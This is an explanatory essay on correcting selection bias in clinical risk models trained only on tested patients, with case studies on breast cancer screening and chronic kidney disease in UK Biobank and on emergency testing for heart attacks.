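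*Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) describes the two steps of Heckman's correction. The analyst first uses data on everyone to model who is observed, and computes the ratio for each person. The analyst then fits the outcome on the observed people, with the ratio as an extra input whose coefficient estimates c.

Balachandar and colleagues prove that Heckman's model is a special case of theirs. In this case, the outcome is the risk score itself, U is normally distributed, and Φ replaces s in the testing equation. The unrecorded part of the testing decision then contains α × U, so it is correlated with the outcome. If α is zero, the correlation disappears and tested people are representative of everyone with the same features.

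The correction is fragile when the same features predict both testing and the outcome, because the ratio is then just another function of those features, and it is nearly linear. The three values above correspond to evenly spaced values of g·X (−0.84, 0 and 0.84). A straight line from 1.40 to 0.35 would pass through 0.87 in the middle, where the true value is 0.80. The analyst has to use this slight curvature, which comes from assuming a bell curve, to separate selection bias from the ordinary effects of the features.

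Economists therefore look for an extra variable that affects whether they see an outcome but not the outcome itself, a condition called an *exclusion restriction*. Kim and Lee show that sometimes neither this variable nor the bell curve is necessary, if the chance of being observed depends on the features in an irregular enough way. Their method recovers the effects of features, but it cannot separate the overall level of the outcome, which is essential for a risk model, from the selection bias. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) explains the difficulty. The data supply two probabilities, the share of people observed and the rate of the outcome among them, but there are three unknowns: the true rate, the tendency to be observed and the correlation between the two.

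HIV surveys show how much the assumed shape can matter. In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, 27% of the women who agreed to a test had HIV, and imputing the missing results from recorded features raised the estimate only to 28%. The researchers then fitted selection models that used the offer of a gift voucher as the extra variable. A normal distribution gave 33% (95% confidence interval 23% to 42%), and another standard shape gave 39% (31% to 47%). With the interviewer's identity in place of the voucher, the two shapes gave 35% and 37%. All four estimates suggest that women with HIV were less willing to take a test, but the size of the correction varies. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* calls the normality assumption a serious limitation because researchers cannot easily test it.

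A yes-or-no outcome makes the problem harder because the data cannot determine both α and the spread of U. For breast cancer, Balachandar and colleagues set α to 1, so that anything that doubles the odds of cancer also doubles the odds of a mammogram, unless a weight in d offsets it. They also assumed that all values of U within some range are equally likely, mainly because this makes the computation much faster.

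### Known prevalence

The first piece of outside knowledge is the *prevalence constraint*, which fixes the share of the whole population that has the disease. In the study, 51% of women had a mammogram, and 3% of those women had a cancer diagnosis. From national statistics, the researchers put the overall rate at 2%. If q is the rate among untested women, then

0.02 = 0.51 × 0.03 + 0.49 × q

which makes q about 1%. Per 1,000 women, 20 have cancer and mammograms find about 15 of them, leaving about 5 cases among the 490 untested women.

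The estimated rate among untested women is sensitive to the outside prevalence figure. If the prevalence were 2.2% instead of 2%, the rate would be 1.4%, and if it were 1.8%, the rate would be 0.6%. A 10% error in the prevalence therefore produces an error of about 40% in the rate for untested women. Balachandar and colleagues refitted the model with prevalences of about 1.8% and 2.2% and found that the weights changed little. This is reassuring about which features predict cancer, but less so about the estimated level of risk.

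The national figure may also not fit these women. It comes from Cancer Research UK and counts new diagnoses, so it also misses women with undiscovered tumours. If the participants were typical of the country, about 2% of them should already have been diagnosed. The shortfall could mean that volunteers differ from other women, rather than that 1% of the untested had undiagnosed cancer. The study period was also the ten years before each woman joined UK Biobank, so women who died of breast cancer during it could not take part.

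*Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* (Li, Dite and colleagues, 2025) compared participants with national rates in the years after they joined. Women under 45 had 1.13 times the expected number of breast cancers (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.21), while older women had fewer than expected. If the same 13% excess applied to the earlier period, the prevalence would be 2.26% and the rate among the untested would rise from 1% to 1.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the younger volunteers may have had more screening than other women their age, in which case part of the excess would be due to greater detection. The Bayesian model can also treat the prevalence as approximate, which seems safer here.

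### Features that affect testing only through risk

The second piece of outside knowledge is the *expertise constraint*. It assumes that certain features affect testing only through risk, because doctors and patients know enough about risk, so those features have zero weight in d. In Balachandar and colleagues' example, taller women may have more mammograms because they have a higher risk of cancer, but not for any other reason. The researchers also applied the constraint to previous breast biopsies and age at first period. They did not apply it to race or deprivation, which can affect access to care, to genetic risk, which doctors may not know, or to age, which determines who is invited for screening.

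This is almost the reverse of an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects testing but not disease. It helps because a feature's total effect on testing is α × b + d. When d is zero and α is 1, that effect equals b, the feature's effect on cancer risk. Researchers know which of the 54,746 women had a mammogram, so data from the untested women now help to estimate how height relates to cancer.

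If the assumption is wrong, the model will treat differences in testing as differences in risk. For example, if a clinic recalls women with a previous biopsy more often than their risk warrants, the fitted model will exaggerate the risk associated with a biopsy. Checking the constraint directly would require comparing testing rates among women with the same true risk, which is unknown for untested women. In their robustness checks, the researchers varied α, the shape of U and the prevalence, but not the list of features under this constraint.

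### What the variance theorem proves

Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one unknown in the model does not, on average, make the others less certain. For any unknown w and a constrained unknown k, the posterior variance of w splits into two parts:

Var(w) = average of Var(w | k) + variance of the average of w given k

The last term cannot be negative, so fixing k never increases the average variance of w. It reduces that average if the best estimate of w depends on k. Both constraints fix an unknown. The expertise constraint sets a weight in d to zero. In Heckman's version of the model, the prevalence constraint fixes the constant term of the outcome equation if the features are scaled to average zero.

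The theorem concerns only precision. It averages over the values that the posterior distribution already allows, so it would hold even if someone fixed an arbitrary weight with no medical knowledge behind it. A false constraint can therefore produce a narrow interval around the wrong answer. Even a true constraint may widen some interval in a particular dataset, because the guarantee applies only on average.

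The evidence on accuracy comes from simulations. The researchers generated 200 datasets, each with 5,000 people and five features, using the version of the model with a yes-or-no outcome. Both constraints generally narrowed the intervals and brought the estimates closer to the true values, except that the expertise constraint did not improve the accuracy of the estimated spread of U. The benefits remained when the researchers quadrupled the number of features or let features interact. But both constraints were true in every dataset, and the fitted model had the same form as the process that generated the data.

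### Predictions for women in UK Biobank

The researchers fitted the model on 70% of the women and used the rest to check its predictions for tested women. For untested women, they used those who returned for a later UK Biobank visit and reported whether they had been diagnosed since joining. They divided each group into fifths by predicted risk. In a third check, they divided women by their estimated value of U and compared how many had a mother or sister with breast cancer, which they had deliberately left out of the model.

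| | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Tested women diagnosed in the study period | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Untested women with a follow-up visit, diagnosed later | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Women with a family history, by estimated U | 7.5% | 15.6% |

The full model's AUC was 0.63 both among tested women and among untested women with follow-up. This is modest, but two established breast cancer models have scored 0.62 and 0.59 in other research. A model that treated untested women as negative scored 0.60 in both groups. Among untested women, the fifth it ranked at highest risk had 2.5 times the cancer rate of the fifth it ranked at lowest risk, the same ratio as for the full model. The full model therefore ranked untested women only slightly better.

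The follow-up result is valuable because outcomes for untested people are rare in this field, but the women who returned were not typical. *Genetic influence on within-person longitudinal change in anthropometric traits* (Kemper, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 50,000 participants of European ancestry had repeat measurements and 284,000 had only the first set. Some follow-up visits were for body scans, and *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses* describes the first 7,334 people to attend. Of these, 4.3% were current smokers, compared with 10.5% of the whole cohort, and 3.1% were from minority ethnic groups, compared with 5.4%. The model may be less accurate at ranking women who did not return, especially those from groups that rarely did.

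The follow-up data also cannot confirm that 1% of untested women had cancer during the study period, because the diagnoses come from later years, when the women were older and many had reached screening age. Women also still had to be tested at some point to be diagnosed.

The family-history result shows that U reflects something real. But the model estimates each woman's U partly from whether she had a mammogram and whether it led to a diagnosis. Women with affected relatives are more likely to be tested and to be diagnosed, so U would be somewhat associated with family history even if the model were wrong about the risk of the untested.

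### A false age trend

The prevalence constraint most clearly improved the estimated effect of age. Without it, the model estimated that breast cancer risk rises and then falls as women approach 45, which contradicts what is known about the disease. The diagnosis rate among tested women follows the same pattern. Women who were 40 or older at the start of the study turned 50 during it and received routine screening invitations, so many had mammograms without any special reason. Younger women who had mammograms more often had a worrying sign.

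A small example shows how this happens and how a known total helps.

| | Younger women | Older women |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 15 | 25 |
| Women tested | 200 | 800 |
| Cases found | 10 | 22 |
| Rate among the tested | 5% | 2.75% |

The true risk is higher in older women, but the tested-only rate is almost twice as high in younger women. Weighting by the testing probability at each age does not help, because it applies the tested-only rates, 5% for younger women and 2.75% for older women, to everyone in each group, for a total of 77.5 cases. If we know that the prevalence is 2%, there are only 40 cases among the 2,000 women, and doctors have found 32. The other 8 are among the 1,000 untested women. Even if all 8 were young, the younger group would have 18 cases and the older group 22, so in this example the known total is enough to prove that risk rises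 with age.

It does not fix how the 8 cases divide between the groups, so the younger group's risk could be anywhere from 1.0% to 1.8%, and the older group's from 2.2% to 3.0%. The Bayesian model produces a single estimate for each group, with an interval, because its assumptions about U and testing determine where the missing cases are likely to be. *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias* (Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues, 2023) uses outside facts about a population more cautiously, to narrow a set of bounds, and applies the method to differences in COVID-19 burden.

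In the UK Biobank data, the tested-only model, more flexible tested-only models, and inverse-probability weighting all produced the false age trend. Balachandar and colleagues also tried *hard pseudo-labels*, which fill in each missing outcome with a definite yes or no. Breast cancer is so uncommon that every untested woman received a no, which made the method equivalent to the untested-as-negative model. That model did not produce the false trend, because it assumes a cancer rate of zero among the untested, and zero is closer to the truth than the rates the tested-only model extrapolates to young women.

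### Were Black and Asian women undertested?

The weights in d estimate which women had fewer mammograms than their risk warranted. The weight for ages 40 to 45 was higher than for younger women, as expected from the screening policy. The weight for genetic risk was negative, meaning that women at high genetic risk had too few mammograms for that risk, probably because their doctors did not know about it. The size of this shortfall depends on α. When the researchers raised α from 1 to 2, which assumes that testing should rise more steeply with risk, the weight became more negative.

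The estimates for Black and Asian women were also negative, which suggests undertesting, but the data included few women from either group, and both 95% intervals included zero. The results are also compatible with no difference or with slightly more testing than the women's risk warranted.

A larger sample would narrow the intervals, but the estimates would still depend on how common cancer is among untested women in each group, which the prevalence constraint barely limits. For example, if a group makes up 1% of the sample and half of it is untested, raising the cancer rate among its untested members from 1% to 5% would raise the overall prevalence only from 2.00% to 2.02%. No national statistic is accurate enough to reveal such a difference, so the estimate for a small group depends mostly on its tested members and the assumed form of the model.

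Using a separate prevalence for each group would help if the figures were accurate. *Ethnicity and breast cancer incidence in over 329,500 women in England* (Gathani, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among women aged 25 to 49, yearly diagnoses per 100,000 were 83.0 for white women, 79.4 for Black Caribbean women and 51.9 for Black African women. If these rates reflect true risk and α is 1, purely risk-based testing would make the odds of a mammogram 4% lower for Black Caribbean women than for white women, and 37% lower for Black African women. The UK Biobank model put all Black women in one category, so it could not make this distinction.

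But diagnoses depend on testing, and Gathani and colleagues point out that differences in screening attendance, or in how often women see a doctor about symptoms, could explain part of the gap. *Major ethnic group differences in breast cancer screening uptake in Scotland* reports that differences in attendance remained after adjustment for deprivation and education. If undertesting has lowered a group's recorded rate, using that rate as a constraint would make the group look healthier than it is and its low level of testing look appropriate. The recorded differences may still be largely real, since Gathani and colleagues cite a large cohort study in which known lifestyle and reproductive risk factors explained most or all of the differences between broader ethnic groups. Measuring undertesting with this model therefore requires a prevalence for each group from a source that does not depend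 on who had a test.

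## Chronic kidney disease: predicting diagnosis under equal testing rates

The breast cancer model needed a national figure for how common the disease is. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing one by using how advanced a disease is at diagnosis. They apply this to chronic kidney disease, a lasting loss of kidney function graded from stage 1 to 5. It has no obvious symptoms at first, so doctors find early cases only by testing. People in a less-tested group are therefore diagnosed later, when they are sicker, whereas in the simplest form of disparate censorship they are never diagnosed. Because of this delay, their recorded risk over any fixed period is too low.

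### Late diagnosis as a sign of less testing

Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups develop a disease at the same time. In each half-year, 10% of the early cases that doctors have not yet found become late cases. Doctors test 30% of late cases per half-year in both groups, but they test 10% of early cases in one group and 5% in the other. After five years, the groups look like this:

| | Better-tested group | Less-tested group |
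|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed early | 46 | 27 |
| Diagnosed late | 34 | 41 |
| Still undiagnosed | 20 | 32 |

A model trained on these diagnoses would estimate the five-year risk at 80% in the better-tested group and 68% in the less-tested group, although everyone in both groups is ill. The problem is visible in the stage at diagnosis, since 60% of diagnoses in the less-tested group came at a late stage, compared with 42% in the better-tested group.

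Cancer researchers already interpret stage this way. *Socio-demographic variation in stage at diagnosis* reports that more deprived patients in England were more likely to be diagnosed at an advanced stage for seven of ten cancers. *Understanding Ethnic Inequalities in Cancer Diagnosis in UK Primary Care* notes that barriers to care can lead to later-stage diagnoses in some ethnic groups.

However, faster disease progression can also cause late diagnosis. If doctors tested the second group as often as the first, but its disease progressed at 21% per half-year instead of 10%, they would eventually find 34% of its cases early, the same share as if they tested half as often and the disease progressed at 10%. Researchers can therefore use stage to measure testing only if they know or assume something about how fast the disease progresses.

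### The hidden Markov model

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use a *hidden Markov model*, which describes an unseen state that changes step by step and is only partly recorded in the data. Here the state is whether the patient has no disease, early disease or late disease. In each period, a healthy person develops early disease with probability h, which depends on their features and group, and an early case becomes a late one with probability p. The model doesn't allow patients to improve. The medical record for each period shows a negative test, an early diagnosis, a late diagnosis or no test. Follow-up stops at diagnosis.

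The model allows testing to depend on the hidden stage, so it replaces the assumption of no unrecorded information with several narrower ones. It assumes that testing depends only on stage and group, that testing rates stay constant over time, and that tests are never wrong. It also assumes that early disease progresses at the same rate in everyone, and that doctors test late cases equally often in every group because severe disease is easy to notice.

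The probability of a patient's record is a sum over all the stage sequences that could have produced it:

P(record) = sum over sequences of [P(sequence) × P(record | sequence)]

Fitting the model means choosing the values of h, p and the testing rates that maximize the product of these probabilities over all patients.

Take a patient in a less-tested group who has a negative test in period 1 and no tests in periods 2 and 3. Let h be 10% and p be 20%. Doctors in this group test 10% of healthy people, 20% of early cases and 60% of late cases per period. In the reference group, they test 50% of early cases and 60% of late ones. The negative test means that the patient was healthy in period 1, which leaves four possibilities:

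| Stages in periods 2 and 3 | Probability, with no test in either period | Share of the total | Chance of diagnosis at reference rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, healthy | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656 | 84.3% | 0% |
| Healthy, early | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.065 | 8.3% | 50% |
| Early, early | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.051 | 6.6% | 75% |
| Early, late | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.006 | 0.8% | 80% |

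The patient has a 15.7% chance of being ill by period 3, compared with 19% without the record of the last two periods. The lack of a test is mild evidence of health because doctors test ill people more often. This was not true under the sepsis method's assumptions. Multiplying the last two columns and summing the products gives a 9.8% chance that doctors would have diagnosed the patient by period 3 at the reference group's testing rates.

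The researchers then lower that figure. Among 1,000 people who start like this patient, the model predicts about 60 diagnoses at the actual testing rates and 121 at the reference rates. They assume that these 60 people would still have been diagnosed with more testing, so they keep those diagnoses. Imputing outcomes for the other 940 at their calculated probabilities would add about 80 more, for a total of 140, so they scale those probabilities down until the total is 121. This reduces the patient's chance to 7.4%. They draw a yes or no with that probability, leave the reference group's outcomes unchanged, and train an ordinary risk model on the resulting data.

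### Diagnosis under someone else's testing rate

The trained model estimates

P(diagnosis by the end of follow-up, if tested like the reference group | X, A)

Diagnosis under equal testing rates is a counterfactual outcome, distinct from disease. In the example of 100 ill people per group, the target would be 80% for both groups if the better-tested group were the reference, and 68% if the other group were. Either choice removes the false difference between the groups, but both targets are below the true figure of 100%.

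Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compare their target to a fairness criterion from *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018). *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* uses the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam treat this route from sex to rejection as fair and propose removing only the effect of sex along unfair routes. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues similarly remove the effect of group on diagnosis that comes through testing and keep the effect that comes through disease, so if poverty damages people's kidneys, poorer patients keep their higher predicted risk.

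### Simulations

Each of 200 simulated datasets had 50,000 patients over ten periods, with a fifth of them in an underdiagnosed group. The testing and progression rates were those of the two groups of 100 above, and doctors also tested 2.5% of healthy people in the reference group and 1% in the underdiagnosed group. The researchers evaluated each model on new simulated patients whose testing did not depend on group. They divided the number of diagnoses by the number predicted, a ratio that is above 1 when the model underestimates risk. These are the ratios in the underdiagnosed group:

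| Scenario | Standard model | Group left out | Imputed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Disease progresses faster in this group | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Some patients are already ill at the start | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.01 |

The paper's abstract gives 1.02 for the top right value. Leaving group membership out of the model, a common attempt at fairness, barely helped. AUC within the underdiagnosed group was 0.70 or 0.71 for every model, including one trained on ideal data. The correction mainly raises the predicted risk of everyone in that group, which hardly changes their ranking.

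Small testing errors had surprisingly large effects. Suppose a patient is ill throughout, has a false negative in period 5 and gets a late-stage diagnosis in period 7. A model that assumes every test is correct can fit this record only if the disease began and became severe within two periods. With enough such patients in the data, the fitted progression rate averaged 65% per period instead of 10%. The fitted testing rates for early cases were also too high, at 44% and 28% instead of 10% and 5%. The model therefore underestimated hidden disease, and the correction removed less than half of the error.

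When disease progressed faster in the underdiagnosed group, the model made the opposite error and predicted about 11% too many diagnoses. Progression was 13% per period in that group and 10% in the reference group, but the model could fit only one rate, so it attributed some of the extra late diagnoses to undertesting.

The researchers did not let the progression rate vary by group, though that is the obvious solution, because the data might not separate fast progression from infrequent testing. Evidence from cancer screening supports their caution. *Modelling multi-cancer screening data to infer on natural history of disease* (Soares, Lange and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar models to simulated trials of a blood test for many cancers. In a typical dataset, even a model with a single undiagnosed stage could not determine how long cancers stay detectable but undiagnosed for 8 of 18 cancer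 types. Splitting the disease into four stages made the problem worse. Supplying outside estimates helped but pulled the results towards those estimates. *A general two-stage progressive model of cancer natural history to project downstaging* (2023) takes these durations as inputs.

Measurements after diagnosis would help more. In *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) studied 2,942 heart failure patients at a New York hospital system, using repeated measurements such as how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. They modeled severity as a starting level plus a constant rate of worsening. Measurements at the first visit show how far the disease has progressed when a group first seeks care, later measurements show how fast its members get worse, and the timing of visits shows how often they seek care at a given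 severity. Black patients first sought care about 3.0 years further into the disease than White patients and had 10% fewer visits at the same severity.

Chiang and colleagues prove that their model can separate the three differences if a given severity produces the same measurements, on average, in every group. Otherwise, the differences in progression are not identifiable. Their data begin with the first visit, so people who never visit are missing. The kidney method includes people without a diagnosis, but it discards everything that happens after diagnosis.

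### The kidney study

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues divided the records of 123,460 UK Biobank participants into ten half-year periods. Doctors diagnosed 3,524 of the participants with kidney disease within five years. After filling in some missing stages, the researchers counted 735 early diagnoses (stages 1 and 2) and 2,789 late ones (stages 3 to 5). They took negative results from a urine test for albumin, a protein that leaks from damaged kidneys.

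The fit failed when healthy people and early cases had separate testing rates, so the researchers set the two rates equal, reasoning that neither has symptoms. Stage at diagnosis therefore matters less than in the simulations. At the estimated average testing rate of 2.5% per half-year, about 31,000 half-years included a urine test, so the group differences in testing come mostly from negative results.

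Diabetes multiplied the odds of being tested by 10.36, and high blood pressure by 2.78. Women had lower odds than men (odds ratio 0.69). Non-White patients and those in the most deprived fifth had higher odds (1.49 and 1.11), perhaps because of illnesses missing from the model. Early-stage disease took an average of four years to become late-stage. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed an estimated 58% of people with the disease, and 80% of those who also had diabetes.

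Among people without diabetes, the ratio of observed to predicted diagnoses was 1.55 for the standard model and 1.01 for the corrected one. Among people with diabetes, the ratios were 1.13 and 1.01. But the "observed" diagnoses include outcomes that the hidden Markov model imputed. An ordinary logistic regression predicts the same total number of cases as its training data contain, both overall and in any group it has an indicator for. The standard model's total therefore matches the recorded diagnoses, and 1.55 means that imputation added about 55% more among people without diabetes. The corrected model was trained on the imputed outcomes, so its ratio would be close to 1 even if the imputation were badly wrong. The researchers used repeated resampling to correct for overfitting, but this does not remove the circularity.

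The imputed outcomes are open to doubt because the researchers treated a normal urine test as proof of healthy kidneys. Doctors can also diagnose the disease from a low filtration rate, which they estimate from creatinine in the blood (Rodwell, Ioannidis and Kim, 2026, *A genetic and clinical risk factor algorithm*). A patient with stage 3 disease can therefore have a normal urine test and be wrongly counted as healthy. Errors of this kind were the most harmful in the simulations.

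The model also estimated that doctors find 58% of late cases within six months and 83% within a year. *Characteristics of patients with undiagnosed stage 3 chronic kidney disease* reports much slower diagnosis in China and several other countries, where 56.0% to 95.5% of patients with stage 3 disease were undiagnosed and only 3.6% to 25.9% of those were diagnosed during follow-up. British doctors may diagnose the disease faster, but if they don't, the kidney model underestimates how much late disease remains undiagnosed.

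Better evidence exists for these same participants, because UK Biobank measured their creatinine and urine albumin at enrolment, as *Multimorbidity and the risk of major adverse kidney events* describes. Comparing these results with the model's estimate of undiagnosed disease at enrolment would be an independent check, but Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues do not report this comparison. Rodwell and colleagues used the blood results to look for missed cases among the 10% of participants with the highest predicted risk. Of those in this group with a low filtration rate, 57% had no recorded diagnosis, although some records were incomplete and a single low reading does not establish chronic disease.

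### Choosing the reference group

In the kidney study, the reference patient is a White man outside the most deprived fifth who has diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. (This is the description in the paper's text. The printed formula sets all three conditions to zero, but the results fit the text, because the formula would not add so many diagnoses among people without diabetes.) The fitted coefficients give a 57-year-old man like this a 33% chance of a urine test in any half-year, compared with 1.4% for a White man of the same age and deprivation level with none of the three conditions. The corrected model therefore predicts what doctors would find if they tested healthy-looking people more than twenty times as often as they do.

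Predicting diagnosis under equal testing rates is useful for comparing patients. Diabetes doubles the odds of a diagnosis in the standard model but raises them by only about half in the corrected one, which suggests that much of its apparent effect came from testing. The predictions are less suitable for estimating how many people need treatment, because extra testing can lead to overdiagnosis. *Modelling the impact of Multi Cancer Early Detection tests* (2025) defines overdiagnosis for cancer as a diagnosis from screening that current care would never have made. In *Potential impact of NICE guidelines on referrals from primary care to nephrology*, Sullivan, Jani and colleagues (2022) report that only 1% to 4% of people with chronic kidney disease progress to kidney failure requiring treatment. Finding the others can still be worthwhile, because some drugs slow the disease, which also raises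 the risk of heart disease.

Even the most-tested group has incomplete diagnoses. In *Diagnosis codes underestimate chronic kidney disease incidence compared with eGFR-based evidence*, Sisk, Cameron and colleagues (2024) found that recorded diagnoses missed kidney disease that was visible in the blood tests of people with type 2 diabetes at 60 English practices.

The reference rate also depends on policy. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the British health service paid family doctors until April 2014 to give people with diabetes a yearly urine albumin test. Most of the kidney study's follow-up took place before the payments ended. Among Welsh patients with stage 3 disease, with or without diabetes, the share tested fell from 46.3% in 2013 to 25.3% in 2019. A model fitted to more recent records could therefore predict fewer diagnoses for the same patients, even if their kidneys were no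 healthier.

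## Heart attack tests: checking predictions against later harm

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues judged their corrected kidney model partly against outcomes they had imputed themselves. A more independent check is possible when a missed disease soon causes visible harm, because that harm may appear in medical records even if nobody ordered a test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used this idea to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack, by which they mean a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart.

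Doctors who suspect a blockage start with an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a blood test for troponin, but neither can confirm one. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. If there is a blockage, the cardiologist can open it during the same procedure with a small tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, in which doctors monitor the heart while it works harder. A stress test costs about $4,000, while catheterisation costs about $28,000 and carries a small risk of stroke.

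The data cover 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out people aged 80 or over and people already too ill to benefit from treatment. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 3% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then received a stent or a bypass operation. The share of tests that lead to treatment is called the *yield*. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted these treatments as positive results because they reasoned that a cardiologist would not catheterise someone in an emergency without intending to treat any blockage. If cardiologists treated one group less often after the same finding, this definition would understate that group's risk. The researchers think this unlikely, since the X-ray is fairly objective and the doctor who orders the test is not the one who treats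 the patient.

Their risk model used more than 16,000 facts available when a patient reached the triage desk, such as past diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom. It was trained to predict yield among tested patients and, to a lesser extent, used patterns of later harm among untested patients. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the patients and used the rest for most of their results.

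### Why they did not fill in the missing results

In the held-out quarter, tests found 266 blockages. If the model's predictions were correct, there were another 2,738 among high-risk patients whom nobody tested, and doctors were missing about 90% of all blockages. Before these tests became widespread, emergency departments missed between 2% and 11%.

The excess probably arose because doctors had information the model lacked, including ECGs, which were done at about 29% of visits. In a 2021 appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that among patients with the same predicted risk, an ECG pattern called ST elevation raised the chance of a test by 7 percentage points and the chance that a test led to treatment by 25 points. Doctors were selecting patients with worrying ECGs for testing, so untested patients were at lower risk than tested patients with the same records.

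The researchers then trained a neural network on the ECG tracings and the original predictions. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had an ECG, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The researchers concluded that the problem "cannot be solved by imputing outcomes to the untested".

The 97.5% figure, however, reflects a change in the predicted outcome as well as the information in the ECGs. The new network predicted treatment for tested patients but later harm for untested ones, and one of its inputs recorded whether the patient had been tested. Only 1.1% of untested patients suffered harm within 30 days, whereas the original model had predicted an average yield of 4.6% for them. Switching to the rarer outcome would have lowered most predictions even if the ECGs had contained no information. The ST elevation result does not have this flaw, so it is better evidence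 that doctors used information missing from the model. It does not show how far the model overestimated risk.

### Judging doctors' choices by recorded outcomes

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model only to sort patients into groups. They then judged each group by observed outcomes, using yield for tested patients and harm in the following 30 days for untested ones. Harm means a heart attack diagnosis confirmed by a troponin test, a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, or death from any cause. A poor model might miss a group that doctors were handling badly, but it could not make a well-handled group look bad, because the final judgement does not use the model's predictions.

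The table divides tested patients into fifths by predicted risk and applies the same cut-offs to everyone else.

| Predicted risk | Yield | Cost per year of life gained | Share of patients tested | Untested patients harmed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,000 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Second | 3.6% | $319,000 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,000 | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,000 | 8.8% | 2.7% |
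| Highest | 42.9% | $46,000 | 38.3% | 5.9% |

The case that doctors test too many low-risk patients needs no assumption about untested people. Doctors used everything they could see to decide whom to test, yet only 1.1% of the tested patients in the lowest-risk fifth needed treatment. At a limit of $150,000 per year of life gained, 62% of all tests were not worth their cost, even though the average cost per year of life gained was only about $90,000. The calculation assumes, based on clinical trials, that treatment prevents 25% of the death and disability from a blockage. With a more favourable 30%, tests in the third fifth would still cost about $158,000 per year of life gained. The calculation also gives no value to a negative result, which might reassure a patient or point the doctor to another diagnosis. Stress tests account for much of the waste, since they exceeded the limit even in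 the highest-risk fifth, while catheterisation was worth its cost in the top three fifths. In national Medicare records, the researchers estimated that 53% of tests were wasteful.

The evidence that doctors also miss high-risk patients is less direct. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test for any group in which more than 2% of untested patients suffer harm within 30 days. The rate was below 2% for untested patients as a whole, but above it for those in the two highest-risk fifths. When patients were divided into tenths, the highest rate was 15.6%, among untested patients in the highest-risk tenth. That group contained only 0.15% of the untested, or about 90 visits in the held-out data.

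### From harm to missed blockages

A rate of harm is not a rate of disease. Let μ be the chance of harm for someone without a blockage, and ζ the extra chance that an untreated blockage adds. Then

P(harm) = μ + ζ × P(blockage)

Nobody knows μ or ζ for these patients. If μ is 1% and ζ is 20%, the 5.9% rate in the highest-risk fifth implies that about 25% of its untested patients had a blockage. If ζ is 40%, the share falls to 12%, and if μ is also 3%, it falls to 7%. The risk model had predicted an average yield of 32% for the same patients.

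Mullainathan and Obermeyer compare the total rate of harm with the 2% guideline, which also includes harm from other causes, so they don't have to choose values. This works if background harm among their patients resembles that in the studies behind the guideline. Those studies mostly concerned people with suspected heart trouble, while the high-risk untested patients had come in with many different complaints and might have had other serious illnesses. The researchers also estimated that the $150,000 limit corresponds to a harm rate of about 3.2%. The rate in the highest-risk fifth exceeds that too, but the rate in the next-highest fifth, 2.7%, does not.

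Deaths came from Social Security records, but the data include other harm only if the patient returned to the same hospital system, and another large hospital is two blocks away. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. This is sensible for the whole population, but undercounting could distort a comparison between groups. If patients from one group more often went to the other hospital after a missed heart attack, doctors would appear to miss fewer of that group's cases.

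The appendix compares testing across groups at equal predicted risk rather than by later harm. Black and Hispanic patients were about 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points less likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk, though the difference for Black patients was only borderline significant. Women were 0.8 points more likely to be tested than men. These differences are sizeable given an overall testing rate of 3%. But they rely on predictions that the researchers had declined to trust for untested patients, so equal predicted risk may not mean equal risk. Comparing later harm among untested patients in each group would give stronger evidence, if the records captured harm equally well across groups.

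### Patients too ill to treat

High rates of harm count against the idea that doctors skipped tests because they could see the patients were safe. But doctors may have recognised the danger and judged a patient too frail for catheterisation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer excluded people with recorded signs of frailty. They also excluded untested patients with a positive troponin test or a diagnosis of heart damage at the visit, assuming that the doctor had considered a blockage and had a reason not to pursue it. The untested patients whom the model flagged averaged 58.5 years old, close to the 57.8 average for tested patients, while patients with recorded reasons against treatment averaged 68.5.

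Frailty can go unrecorded, so the researchers used the absence of an ECG to identify untested patients whose doctors probably never suspected a blockage. Doctors order an ECG whenever they suspect a blockage, even if the patient is unfit for catheterisation, because the result guides drug treatment and monitoring. In the highest-risk quarter, 27% of untested patients had no ECG, and 4.3% of those came to harm. Doctors also routinely order a troponin test when they suspect a blockage. In the same quarter, 59% of untested patients did not have this test, and 6.6% of those came to harm.

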